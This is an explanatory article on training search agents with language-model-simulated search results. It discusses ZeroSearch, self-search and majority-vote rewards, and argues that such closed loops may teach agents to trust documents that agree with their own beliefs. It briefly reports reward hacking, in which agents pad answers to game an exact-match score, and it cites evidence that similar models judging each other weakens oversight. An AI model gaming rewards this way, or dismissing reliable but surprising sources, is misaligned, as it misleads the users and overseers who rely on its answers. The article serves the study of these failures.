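# Closed epistemic loops in search agents trained on simulated search results

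## How a language model takes the place of the search engine in training

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results and then answers a question, often over several rounds. Developers train these agents by giving them many thousands of questions and rewarding correct answers. In 2025, some developers replaced the real search engine in this training with a second language model, the simulator, which writes every document returned for the agent's queries. Simulators are cheap to run and easy to control. However, their pages may mostly repeat what language models already believe. An agent trained on them may then learn to treat agreement with its own beliefs as confirmation and mishandle reliable sources that contain unexpected information.

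### The agent, its reward and its beliefs

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set out a format for search agents that later work has widely copied; *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) still followed it in September 2026. The instructions tell the model to reason first and, if it lacks some knowledge, to write a query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, software pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine, and pastes the results into the text between another pair of markers. The model then continues with those results in view. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches its limit on actions.

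*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) prints a run in which the agent is asked for the birthplace of the father of Clara Novello, a singer. The agent's first query restates the question and returns five snippets. One names the father as Vincent Novello, but none gives his birthplace. The agent then searches for Vincent Novello's birthplace, finds several snippets that give London, and answers "London, England".

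Reinforcement learning is what turns an ordinary language model into an agent that does this well. For each training question the model produces several complete attempts, called rollouts. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that text like that of the high-scoring rollouts becomes more probable. Jin and colleagues use the simplest possible rule: one point if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly, nothing otherwise. A score of this type, which depends only on whether the final answer matches, is an outcome reward, and the reference answer is the answer key. No part of the score depends on which queries the agent wrote or on how it weighed one document against another. In symbols, training looks for the agent $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

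$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\mathcal{R}})\big] - \beta\, K_{\mathcal{R}}(\theta)$$

where $x$ is a training question, $y_{\mathcal{R}}$ is a rollout that the agent writes with the help of the search engine $\mathcal{R}$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over questions and rollouts. $K_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures how far the agent has drifted from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. The engine $\mathcal{R}$ is the part that simulation changes.

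A language model starts this training with a great deal of information already in its weights, the billions of numbers set by its earlier training on web text. Its parametric belief, or prior, is what it would answer from those weights alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) formally separates this source of answers from retrieved documents. Without documents, the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ with probability $P(a \mid q)$. With a retrieval system, the probability becomes $\sum_d P(a \mid q, d)\,P_{\mathrm{ret}}(d \mid q)$, a sum over documents, each weighted by the chance that the system retrieves it. The accuracy of parametric beliefs varies with the kind of question. Jin and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family without any search and found that it gave the exact reference answer to 40.8 percent of the questions in TriviaQA,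 a trivia collection, but to only 3.1 percent in MuSiQue, where each question chains several facts together.

### Why developers replace the real engine

Developers most often give cost as their reason for replacing the search engine with a language model. ZeroSearch (Sun et al., Alibaba, May 2025) estimates the cost of a training run of 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and five rollouts per question. At about one search per rollout, the 64,000 rollouts would require about 64,000 queries, which would cost $586.70 through a paid API for Google search. A simulator would instead need graphics processors for the roughly 12 hours of the run, which would cost $17.70 for a model with 3 billion parameters, $35.40 for one with 7 billion and $70.80 for one with 14 billion.

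The saving depends heavily on the search API used for comparison. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 720,000 calls would cost just over $500, based on 30,000 questions with eight rollouts each and three searches per rollout. Its price per call is about a thirteenth of what Sun and colleagues assume. At that rate, the 64,000 queries would cost around $45, less than the processor time for the largest simulator. Live search is still expensive for long runs with many searches per question, but simulation is not always eight to thirty-three times cheaper.

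Lower prices would not solve the other problems with training on the live web. For *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained with real search engines and had to build a cluster of 50 servers to handle bursts of about 4,096 simultaneous requests. Search providers capped the request rate, at 200 per second in one example, and some websites returned irrelevant pages or nothing to the crawler. The team stored results for about seven days to avoid paying for the same query twice. Live search is also slow. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes two otherwise identical training runs, one on a local copy of Wikipedia and one on live Google results; the local run was 13.1 times faster and ended with accuracy 1.88 percent lower. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) adds that nobody can exactly repeat an experiment on the live web.

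A developer also cannot control the quality of the documents a real search engine returns. They cannot, for example, make Google return easy results in the first week of training and poor ones in the last. Sun and colleagues list this problem before cost, and much of their method is designed to solve it.

### ZeroSearch step by step

Sun and colleagues first prompt a language model to answer questions over several rounds with the help of a real search engine, and keep the pairs of queries and returned documents. A language model then judges whether each document contains enough information to answer its query, and labels it "useful" if it does and "noisy" if it does not. A noisy document is therefore unhelpful but not necessarily false.

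Sun and colleagues use the labeled pairs to fine-tune the simulator, which means training an existing model a little further on a narrow task. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and use the largest by default. Search results written by an untuned model differ noticeably in style from a real engine's, and agents trained on them do worse. After fine-tuning, the simulator writes in the clipped style of search snippets, and changing one word in its prompt switches it between useful and noisy output.

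The prompt is short. It opens with "You are the Google search engine" and asks for five useful or five noisy documents of about 30 words each. It then gives the question the agent is trying to answer, the answer key, and the agent's query. Sun and colleagues include the question and its answer to extend the simulator's coverage beyond what its weights hold, which also lets outside information into the loop. In their example of a query about the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, the useful documents name *The Angel of Darkness* more than once. The noisy documents stay on the subject, covering the television adaptation and the plot of the original, but never give the sequel's title.

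During the agent's training the simulator's weights stay fixed, but the share of noisy results rises. When a fraction $t$ of the training steps is complete, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p(t) = p_s + (p_e - p_s)\,\frac{4^{t} - 1}{3}$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities, and 4 is the default base of the exponential. For agents built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen models, $p_s$ is 0 and $p_e$ is 0.75. Halfway through training, $4^{1/2} - 1 = 1$, so the probability is one third of 0.75, or 0.25. Two thirds of the increase comes in the second half. Averaged over the whole run, about 29 percent of result sets are noisy. Smaller agents get different schedules: from 0 to 0.25 for the three-billion-parameter Qwen models, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for Llama models of the same size, which come from Meta. The idea is that the agent first learns the format and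 the task from good results and then has to cope with bad ones.

The reward is again an outcome reward, though a graded one. In early trials with an exact-match score, Sun and colleagues found that agents produced very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. They switched to the F1 score:

$$r = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

Here $IN$ is the number of words that the agent's answer shares with the answer key, $PN$ is the number of words in the agent's answer, and $RN$ is the number in the key. If the key is "London, England" and the agent answers "London", the reward is $2 \times 1 / (1 + 2)$, or about 0.67. A 20-word answer that contains both "London" and "England" gets a reward of $4/22$, or about 0.18.

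The record of a rollout contains both the agent's own words and the simulator's documents, and a naive training procedure would adjust the agent's weights on all of it. Sun and colleagues exclude the document tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) from the loss, the quantity that drives the adjustment. Search-R1 does the same, and Jin and colleagues found that average accuracy on seven question sets was 43.1 percent with this exclusion and 34.3 percent without it. Training therefore does not push the agent to reproduce the sentences of a simulated document, whether true or false. The documents still affect the weights indirectly, because they influence what the agent writes next, and the reward then strengthens or weakens that way of writing.

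After training, the developers replace the simulator with Google. Transfer is how well an agent trained on simulated search performs with a real search engine. Sun and colleagues report that their agents match or beat agents trained with real search.

### Four kinds of training source

ZeroSearch is one of four main ways to source the training documents, which differ in how much language models contribute to the documents.

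Zheng and colleagues train their agent on the live web. It sends its queries to a real search engine, so the pages it retrieves, accurate or not, were not generated by a model for the training run. A separate reading agent goes through the pages segment by segment and passes on what is relevant. They argue that training in a more controlled setting assumes the needed information can always be found, which is not true of the open web.

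A fixed corpus is a stored collection of documents that the agent searches with a local tool. Search-R1 uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages per query. More recent corpora resemble the live web more closely. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trains on ClueWeb22, a frozen crawl of web pages, and switches to live search for testing. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a corpus to which the developers add related real pages for every training question. Zhang and colleagues point out two defects of fixed corpora. An old snapshot can conflict with the answer key, so that training punishes correct reasoning, and Wikipedia overlaps heavily with the text modern models were first trained on.

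A language model can also write a fixed corpus. For SearchGym, Zhang and colleagues had one write some 3,600 encyclopedia-style documents about invented people and organizations, and derived about 41,000 questions from them. They call the result a closed-loop environment, meaning that its documents are sufficient to solve every question. In the worry about simulated search, "closed loop" instead means a training set-up in which the documents contain no information about the world beyond what models' weights already hold.

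When the simulator is separate from the agent, as in ZeroSearch, a second model writes the documents on demand. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which Alibaba's Qwen Team released in June 2026, extends this approach from search to seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, Android phones and software repositories. Its two models, of 35 and 397 billion parameters, predict what an environment would return next from the interaction history and the agent's latest action. The developers trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments. For search, the simulator's instructions contain the target question, the reference answer and a rule against leaking that answer. The Qwen Team argues that a simulator can deliberately present difficulties that a real engine produces only by chance, such as partial results that force the agent to look further. It does not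 defend simulation as a way to save money.

Finally, the agent can write its own search results. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, keep the Search-R1 format, but the software no longer halts the model after a query. Instead, the model fills in the "retrieved" information from its own weights, reasons about it and answers, all in a single pass. The engine $\mathcal{R}$ then drops out of the training objective, because the documents follow the same probability distribution as the rest of the agent's text. Fan and colleagues report that this cuts training time by a factor of 5.5 compared with ZeroSearch. To measure how much knowledge a model can draw on, they sampled 1,024 answers per question from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At least one answer was correct for 81.2 percent of TriviaQA questions. The correct answer was hard to pick out, however, and a majority vote among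 the samples helped only slightly, since wrong answers also recur.

### The worry as a four-step argument

*Qwen-AgentWorld* identifies part of the problem, warning that imitating a real search engine may inject "fabricated but plausible-looking facts that the agent later treats as true". The closed-loop worry is about a habit of judgment rather than false content, and it could arise even if most of the simulated content were true.

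1. Simulated documents inherit model beliefs. A simulator has only its weights and its prompt to write from. Wherever the prompt does not settle a matter, the document will assert what the simulator's own parametric beliefs make probable, errors included.

2. Simulated documents rarely contradict the agent. If simulator and agent hold similar beliefs, then the contradiction rate, the share of searches in which a document asserts something incompatible with the agent's parametric belief, will be low. This does not follow from inheritance alone. Sun and colleagues used Qwen simulators to train Llama agents as well as Qwen agents, and models of different sizes and makers can disagree.

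3. Training makes agreement a cue. The outcome reward pays for correct answers, however the agent reached them. Suppose that in training a document that fits the agent's prior usually leads to a rewarded answer, while one that clashes with it is usually worthless. Leaning on agreement then raises the reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens the tendency to do so.

4. The habit persists with real sources. The agent's weights do not change when developers connect it to a real engine. There it will sometimes meet a surprising source, a reliable document whose content its prior makes improbable. An agent with the habit would pass over such a document, or go on searching until it found one that agreed with it.

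The conclusion depends on every step of the argument. A simulator could repeat an agent's errors in every search without harming the agent's judgment, as long as the agreement earned no extra reward. An agent that did learn to rely on agreement might stop as soon as it had better evidence from real documents, such as dates, named authors and corroboration between sources.

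## What makes the loop closed, and where outside information enters

The first step of the argument is that simulated documents inherit model beliefs. This depends on what information the simulator uses besides what is stored in its weights. Some training set-ups add none, while others add facts that did not come from any model.

### A definition of closure

Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world that bear on a training question, $\psi$ for the simulator's weights, $c$ for its prompt and $D$ for the document it writes. Apart from chance in the sampling, the weights and the prompt fully determine the document. Therefore

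$$P(D \mid \psi, c, W) = P(D \mid \psi, c)$$

Given the simulator's weights and prompt, the document it produces is conditionally independent of the world, meaning that a change in the world does not change the probability of any document. If a country gets a new prime minister tomorrow, a real search engine will soon return different pages, but a frozen simulator with the same prompt will keep producing the old name. A reader who already knew everything in the weights and the prompt would therefore learn nothing more about the world from the document.

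The equation holds for every simulator, including one whose prompt contains the correct answer. For the loop to be closed, the prompt must add nothing about the world either. With $\theta$ for the agent's weights and $x$ for the training question, the condition is

$$I(W; D \mid \theta, \psi, x) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The question $x$ belongs among the givens because it contains a little information itself (a question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father implies that he has a recorded one), and the agent sees it in any case.

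An agent in a closed loop can still learn facts from the simulator. The agent has no direct access to the simulator's weights, and a 14-billion-parameter simulator probably holds many facts that a 3-billion-parameter agent lacks. The loop excludes only information that neither model holds.

Real web pages open the loop, but they can be wrong, although their errors need not match those of the models in training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that the web increasingly contains synthetic text that readers cannot distinguish from human writing. Even live search is therefore only partly independent of language models, and so only partly open.

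### Four channels from the world to the agent

Most of what a simulator can write comes from its pretraining on web text. Sun and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter Qwen agent with simulators of three sizes, then tested it with Google. Its average accuracy on seven question sets was 30.5 percent after training with the smallest simulator, 33.5 percent with the middle one and 34.5 percent with the largest. Larger models hold more facts, which may explain part of the gain. Sun and colleagues instead credit better imitation of a search engine and a cleaner separation of useful from noisy documents, but their results are consistent with either explanation.

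The simulator's fine-tuning on real search results is a second channel for outside information. It is meant to teach style, but the training snippets also contain facts, some of which may end up in the weights. Fine-tuning raised the agent's average from 31.5 to 34.5 percent with the 14-billion-parameter simulator, and from 29.4 to 30.5 percent with the three-billion-parameter one. These figures again don't separate the effect of style from that of content. Both channels close before the agent's first rollout, because the simulator's weights do not change after that. Under the definition above, any information that entered through them counts as part of what the models already contain.

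The answer key in the simulator's prompt is a source of outside information throughout the agent's training. Sun and colleagues take their training questions and answers from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which Fan and colleagues list as manually created from Wikipedia. If the simulator would have given the correct answer with probability $p$, the key adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so it adds more when the simulator is less likely to be right. It adds about 0.15 bits for an answer the simulator would have given 90 percent of the time, and about 6.6 bits for one it would have given 1 percent of the time.

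This channel narrows as training goes on, because noisy documents leave the key out and their share rises.

Information from the answer key also enters through the reward, which changes the agent's weights without passing through the documents. An all-or-nothing score gives at most one bit per rollout. The F1 score can give somewhat more because it measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the key. It also encourages certain habits, but these have more to do with incentives than with information.

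### What the answer key settles in a two-hop question

The question about Clara Novello's father takes two hops, first identifying him and then finding where he was born. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the snippets in the run they print came from Google or the simulator, but their prompt template would give a simulator the question, the reference answer "London, England" and the agent's current query. On the first query, "place of birth of Clara Novello's father", nothing in that prompt names Vincent Novello, so the simulator would have to supply his name from its weights.

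Suppose the simulator misidentifies the singer Clara's father as another musician, an imaginary Pietro Novello. It is prompted to write useful documents, and the answer key is London, so it may well write that Pietro Novello, Clara's father, was born in London. The agent would then search for Pietro Novello's birthplace. That query goes into the simulator's prompt, and five more snippets may say he was born in London. The agent answers "London, England" and receives the full reward. The answer is correct because a person wrote it into the key. The father's name and the claim that Pietro was born in London are both false, but the agent gets the same reward as it would for a correct chain of facts.

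Sometimes the key does help to identify the intermediate fact. If $b$ is a candidate for the missing link and $k$ is the key, a simulator that reasoned consistently would weigh the candidates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(b \mid k) \propto P(k \mid b)\,P(b)$$

Suppose the simulator assigns Vincent a probability of 0.6 and Pietro 0.4, and assigns a London birth a probability of 0.9 for Vincent and 0.3 for Pietro. The key then raises Vincent's probability only to 0.82, because many people were born in London. Sun and colleagues print another two-hop question, which asks for the spouse of the actor who played the sergeant major in the film *We Were Soldiers*. The key is Katharine Ross. Suppose the simulator also assigns the right actor, Sam Elliott, 0.6, and assigns Ross a probability of 0.9 of being his spouse but only 0.001 of being the rival candidate's. The key then raises Elliott's probability above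 0.999. These probabilities are invented, and language models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, but an answer constrains the earlier steps far more when it fits few candidates.

The simulator gets even less help with facts other than the answer. When the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the answer key is Tom Dumoulin. One useful snippet from the simulator correctly ranks Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third.

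### Training set-ups ranked by closure

The table lists set-ups from most open to most closed. It shows documents and reward separately because a set-up can be closed in one and open in the other.

| Set-up | Outside information in the documents | Outside information in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | Current web pages | Answer key |
| Fixed corpus of real pages | Pages up to the date of the copy | Answer key |
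| Simulator with the answer key (Sun and colleagues) | The answer key | Answer key |
| Simulator without the answer key | None | Answer key |
| Self-search (Fan and colleagues) | None, and no second model | Answer key |
| Self-search rewarded by majority vote | None, and no second model | None |

Fan and colleagues use a coarser scale with three grades: "full-real" for search in a corpus or on the web, "semi-real" for a separate simulator, and "full-sim" for self-search. They grade by where the documents come from, so simulators with and without the answer key get the same grade.

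A fixed corpus ranks below live search as a source of outside information because it goes out of date and because much of it may already be in the models' weights. It still keeps the loop open, since weights store text imperfectly and a stored page gives the exact date or name. A corpus about invented people, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built for SearchGym, does not fit this ranking well. It contains no information about the real world, but the agent has no earlier beliefs about these people for the documents to repeat, so closure alone does not make documents agree with an agent.

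Fan and colleagues had a frozen copy of the agent's starting model provide the information, a setup close to a simulator without the answer key. After about 100 training steps, the reward stagnated or fell sharply. A Llama agent with eight billion parameters averaged 22.4 percent accuracy, compared with 43.1 percent when it wrote its own information. Closure cannot explain this failure, because ordinary self-search is at least as closed and trained well.

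In self-search the simulator's weights are the agent's weights, $\psi = \theta$, so the documents cannot contain facts the agent lacks, and they change with the agent at each update. The answer key still enters through the reward. Fan and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. Documents without new facts can still be useful, because a model does not always produce what its weights hold. In Fan and colleagues' tests without a search engine, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model reached 25.0 percent when only prompted to reason step by step, 38.6 percent after reinforcement learning without the search format and 43.1 percent after self-search training.

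Training loses its last source of outside information when the model also supplies the answers it is graded against. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to each question, treat the most common one as correct and reward the answers that match it. They tested this mostly on mathematics, and Fan and colleagues later combined it with self-search. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that such a reward contains no more information about correctness than the model's sampled answers do.

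If a model answers "Genoa" in 40 percent of samples and "London" in 35 percent, majority-vote training rewards "Genoa" and makes it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular false answer gains votes each round, and proposes breaking it with checks by an external tool. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from a sampling error, in which the majority answer in a small sample differs from the model's most probable answer. Larger samples make only sampling errors rarer.

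Majority voting still works well on some tasks. Zuo and colleagues raised a mathematical Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. At the start, the majority answer was correct for only 37 percent of the problems, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the majority answer even when it was also wrong, so they correctly received no reward. Factual questions benefit less from this effect because, as Fan and colleagues suggest, the same wrong answer may recur across samples.

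Fan and colleagues still found gains on factual questions. A Llama model with three billion parameters averaged about 55 percent when trained with majority voting, against 35.2 percent when the reward used the answer key. The eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.7 percent at best, against 43.1 percent. The comparison favors majority voting because those models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. With no outside information in the loop, the gains must come from better use of information already in the weights.

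### Why a frozen simulator does not cause model collapse

Model collapse is another process in which models learn from earlier models' output. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes it as a degenerative process in which the text each generation of models produces pollutes the next generation's training set. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: each generation sees only a finite sample, each model can only approximate the true distribution, and each training run finds only an approximate solution. Several studies in that review found that keeping real data in every generation's training set reduces the damage.

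ZeroSearch keeps its simulator frozen and never retrains it on the agent's output, so the simulator's errors do not build up over repeated rounds of training. The agent also does not learn to imitate the simulated documents, because training excludes their tokens from the loss. In both respects, ZeroSearch differs from model collapse, in which each new model learns to reproduce the previous one's text.

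Self-search is somewhat closer to the recursive case because the model repeatedly learns from its own output. But when the reward uses an answer key, people's knowledge influences which outputs the training strengthens. With majority voting, it has no such influence. Fan and colleagues report that training with majority voting breaks down more often, which they attribute to the model's answers becoming unexpectedly deterministic. This failure happens while training a single model, not across successive generations of models.

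### Iterated learning and convergence to the prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) derived a more exact result about beliefs for iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from data generated by the previous one. Every learner starts with the same prior $P(h)$ over hypotheses, updates it by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities and uses it to generate data for the next learner. As the chain grows, the probability that the latest learner holds hypothesis $h$ converges to $P(h)$, whatever data the first learner saw.

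The proof is short. Suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data $d$ that this learner generates then have probability $P(d) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)P(h)$, and the next learner's hypothesis has probability

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

If one learner's hypotheses follow the prior, the next learner's therefore do too. If the chain can move between all hypotheses and does not cycle through them at fixed intervals, a standard theorem guarantees that it converges to the prior from any starting point. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the prior acts at every link, while the original data enter only once.

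A small example shows how much the number of links matters. Suppose the learners' prior gives the true one of two hypotheses a probability of only 20 percent. Each learner passes on one report, which has a 90 percent chance of matching the hypothesis that learner holds. If the first report comes from someone who holds the truth, the first learner adopts the true hypothesis with probability 63 percent, the second with probability 43 percent, and the fifth with probability 23 percent, close to the limit of 20 percent.

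Training with a frozen simulator resembles one link of such a chain, but it departs from the model. Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners share a prior and a learning procedure, but a Qwen simulator and a Llama agent differ in their weights and training. Their learners learn only from the previous learner's data, whereas a search agent's reward also depends on an answer key that people wrote. The agent learns from rewards rather than by applying Bayes' rule to the documents. Convergence to the prior also requires learners who pick hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much data they pass on, and a slight bias can grow into a strong one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) treats whether a language model decides randomly or deterministically as an open question to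 be tested case by case.

Successive generations of models could restore much of the chain. A developer might train the next simulator on text from the current agent, or agents might publish reports that enter the training data of later models. If these models came from similar starting points and received few new facts from outside, the prior would influence every generation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, built such a chain with ten generations. For each generation, they fine-tuned the same original model on 50,000 passages from the previous one, so all the learners began with the same biases. They describe the parallel with iterated learning as structural and do not claim mathematical equivalence. They also cite a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if its in-context learning approximates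 Bayesian inference.

The damage in Guo and colleagues' experiment took several generations to appear. A score for how systematically the form of a sentence follows its meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding a random 30 percent of passages in each generation did not sustain the score, but discarding the 30 percent that did worst on tests of comprehension and consistency did. Another language model rated these passages, so the selection worked without new facts from outside. Because the score measures linguistic structure, the experiment does not establish whether selection by answer keys would keep factual beliefs from drifting over many generations. The Novello example gives a reason for doubt, since a key can leave the intermediate facts unchecked.

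## What simulated documents get wrong, and how seldom they contradict the agent

The mistaken identity in the Novello example is made up, but published samples from a simulator contain similar errors. Sun and colleagues print five useful and five noisy documents that their 14-billion-parameter simulator wrote for each of two questions.

### Errors in ZeroSearch's sample documents

For the question about the 2018 Tour de France, one useful document puts the winner, Geraint Thomas, in third place, where Chris Froome actually finished. Another correctly calls the race the 105th Tour, a fact the simulator had to take from its weights.

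The other question is about *The Angel of Darkness*, Caleb Carr's 1997 sequel to *The Alienist*. One useful document dates it to 1994, the year *The Alienist* came out. Another lists the sequel with the date 2018 and *The Alienist* with 2017. These may be the dates of later editions, but a reader couldn't tell from the snippet.

The noisy documents contain errors too. One identifies the title character of Carr's *The Alienist* as "John Corrigan", although his name is Laszlo Kreizler. Another credits an unnamed Swiss rider with winning the Tour in the two years after January 2017, but British riders won both races.

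In these samples, the simulator is accurate on facts supplied in its prompt but unreliable on others. None of the errors would affect the agent's reward, because none concerns the final answer. The samples don't establish an error rate, because there are only 20 documents and Sun and colleagues chose them to illustrate the difference between useful and noisy output. Real search snippets also contain mistakes.

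### How closely models can imitate real search results

AgentWorldBench, a test set released with *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026, compares simulated responses with real ones on a larger scale. Its developers ran strong agents in seven kinds of real environment and recorded what each environment returned. The model being tested receives the session history and the agent's latest action, then predicts the response. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the recorded response and scores it from one to five on format, factuality, consistency, realism, and quality, which combines completeness and concision. The final score is the average, rescaled to a maximum of 100. The set contains 2,170 cases, about a fifth of them from search.

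Every model scored lowest on search. The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models had the best search score, 37.82, followed by GPT-5.4 at 37.26. The best scores in two other domains were 70.10 for calls to software tools and 68.49 for software engineering. These models are much newer than the ones Sun and colleagues used as simulators, and most are probably far larger.

Factuality scored lowest of the five qualities with all three judge models the Qwen Team tried. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model's factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 during training, the largest relative gain of the five, but it remained the lowest. These figures are averages over all seven environments, so they do not measure search separately.

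A score of 38 reflects how closely the simulated search results match real ones, and does not mean that 62 percent of the simulated statements were false. The judge's instructions for search require the facts and sources in the real results to match and the top-ranked results to appear, so a simulator that wrote five accurate snippets about five other pages would lose points. Search results are also hard to predict because they depend on a constantly changing index that the simulator cannot access, whereas the output of a shell command follows largely from the command and what happened earlier in the session. One real search engine would probably also score well below 100 against another, and without that baseline it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is error and how much is unpredictability.

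A second set of tests in *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests that simulators find it easier to stay coherent than to match real search results. These tests use fixed rules to check whether a simulator follows its instructions and stays consistent over a long session. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.6 percent of the checks for search but scored only 29.30 when the judge compared its results with real ones.

### Recent events and obscure facts

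*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists outdated knowledge and facts that appear rarely in the training data among the causes of false output. No frozen simulator can avoid outdated knowledge, but it is mostly not a problem for ZeroSearch, whose training questions come from collections published in 2018 and 2019, several years before its simulators. ZeroSearch may have the reverse problem when the answer key is older than the models' knowledge. For example, if a question asks who currently holds some office, a useful document could repeat the key's outdated answer and contradict an agent that was right.

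Obscure facts are a more serious difficulty. SimpleQA is a collection of 4,326 short factual questions, and according to *HalluLens* (2025), Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of them. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters answered 5.1 percent of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 64.3 percent of TriviaQA. ZeroSearch's default simulator is from the same family and is the same size. It can therefore fail to produce a fact that is on Wikipedia, where a real search engine would find it. A chatbot can decline to answer in such a case, but the simulator's prompt calls for five documents whatever the query, so it has to write them even without the fact.

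Newer models still make such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without external tools, partly on questions that require telling similar scientists apart. On one version of the test, hallucination rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent. Some errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

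### Why error and contradiction are different

The first premise of the closed-loop argument, that simulated documents inherit model beliefs, concerns where their content comes from. The second is that the documents rarely contradict the agent, and errors alone cannot settle it. Over $N$ searches, the contradiction rate is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some document in } D_i \text{ is incompatible with } b_i\big]$$

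where $D_i$ is the set of documents returned for search $i$, $b_i$ is what the agent believed about the matter before reading them, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The truth does not appear in this formula. The snippet that ranks Thomas third contradicts an agent that knows he won, but it agrees with an agent that makes the same mistake.

A simplified case shows what the rate depends on. Suppose that each search returns a single claim about the matter in question. Let $R$ be the share of searches in which both the claim and the agent's belief are right, $E$ the share in which both are wrong, and $m$ the fraction of those joint errors in which the two wrong answers are the same. Claim and belief agree only if both are right or both make the same mistake, so

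$$C = 1 - R - mE$$

Suppose an agent's beliefs are right 40 percent of the time, and a simulator is right in all those cases and in another 20 percent of searches. Then $R$ and $E$ are both 0.4. The contradiction rate is 36 percent if the two models make the same mistake in 60 percent of their joint errors, and 56 percent if they make the same mistake in only 10 percent. Now suppose a real source is right 95 percent of the time, including every case in which the agent is right, and never shares the agent's mistakes. It would contradict the agent in 60 percent of searches.

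With these invented numbers, simulated search contradicts the agent far less often than real search does if the models share most of their mistakes, and almost as often if they don't. The second premise therefore depends largely on $m$, and researchers have measured a similar quantity.

### How often models make the same mistake

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed in 60 percent of these cases on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed in 42.3 percent, against 12.7 percent for random choice.

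Related models share more of their errors. On the second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and a further 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by being right. Their measure is

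$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected if they had the same accuracies but made independent mistakes. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would with independent mistakes, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar. Similarity rose with the models' capability.

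In one example, Goel and colleagues asked a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, which ZeroSearch also uses, to judge other models' answers using only its own knowledge. It accepted 71 percent of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 67 percent of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, answering 51 percent correctly against the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after a correction for accuracy.

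All of ZeroSearch's simulators are Qwen2.5 models, as are four of the six agents in its main experiments; the other two are Llama models. If the multiple-choice results carry over, the simulators and the Qwen agents should share more mistakes than an arbitrary pair of models would.

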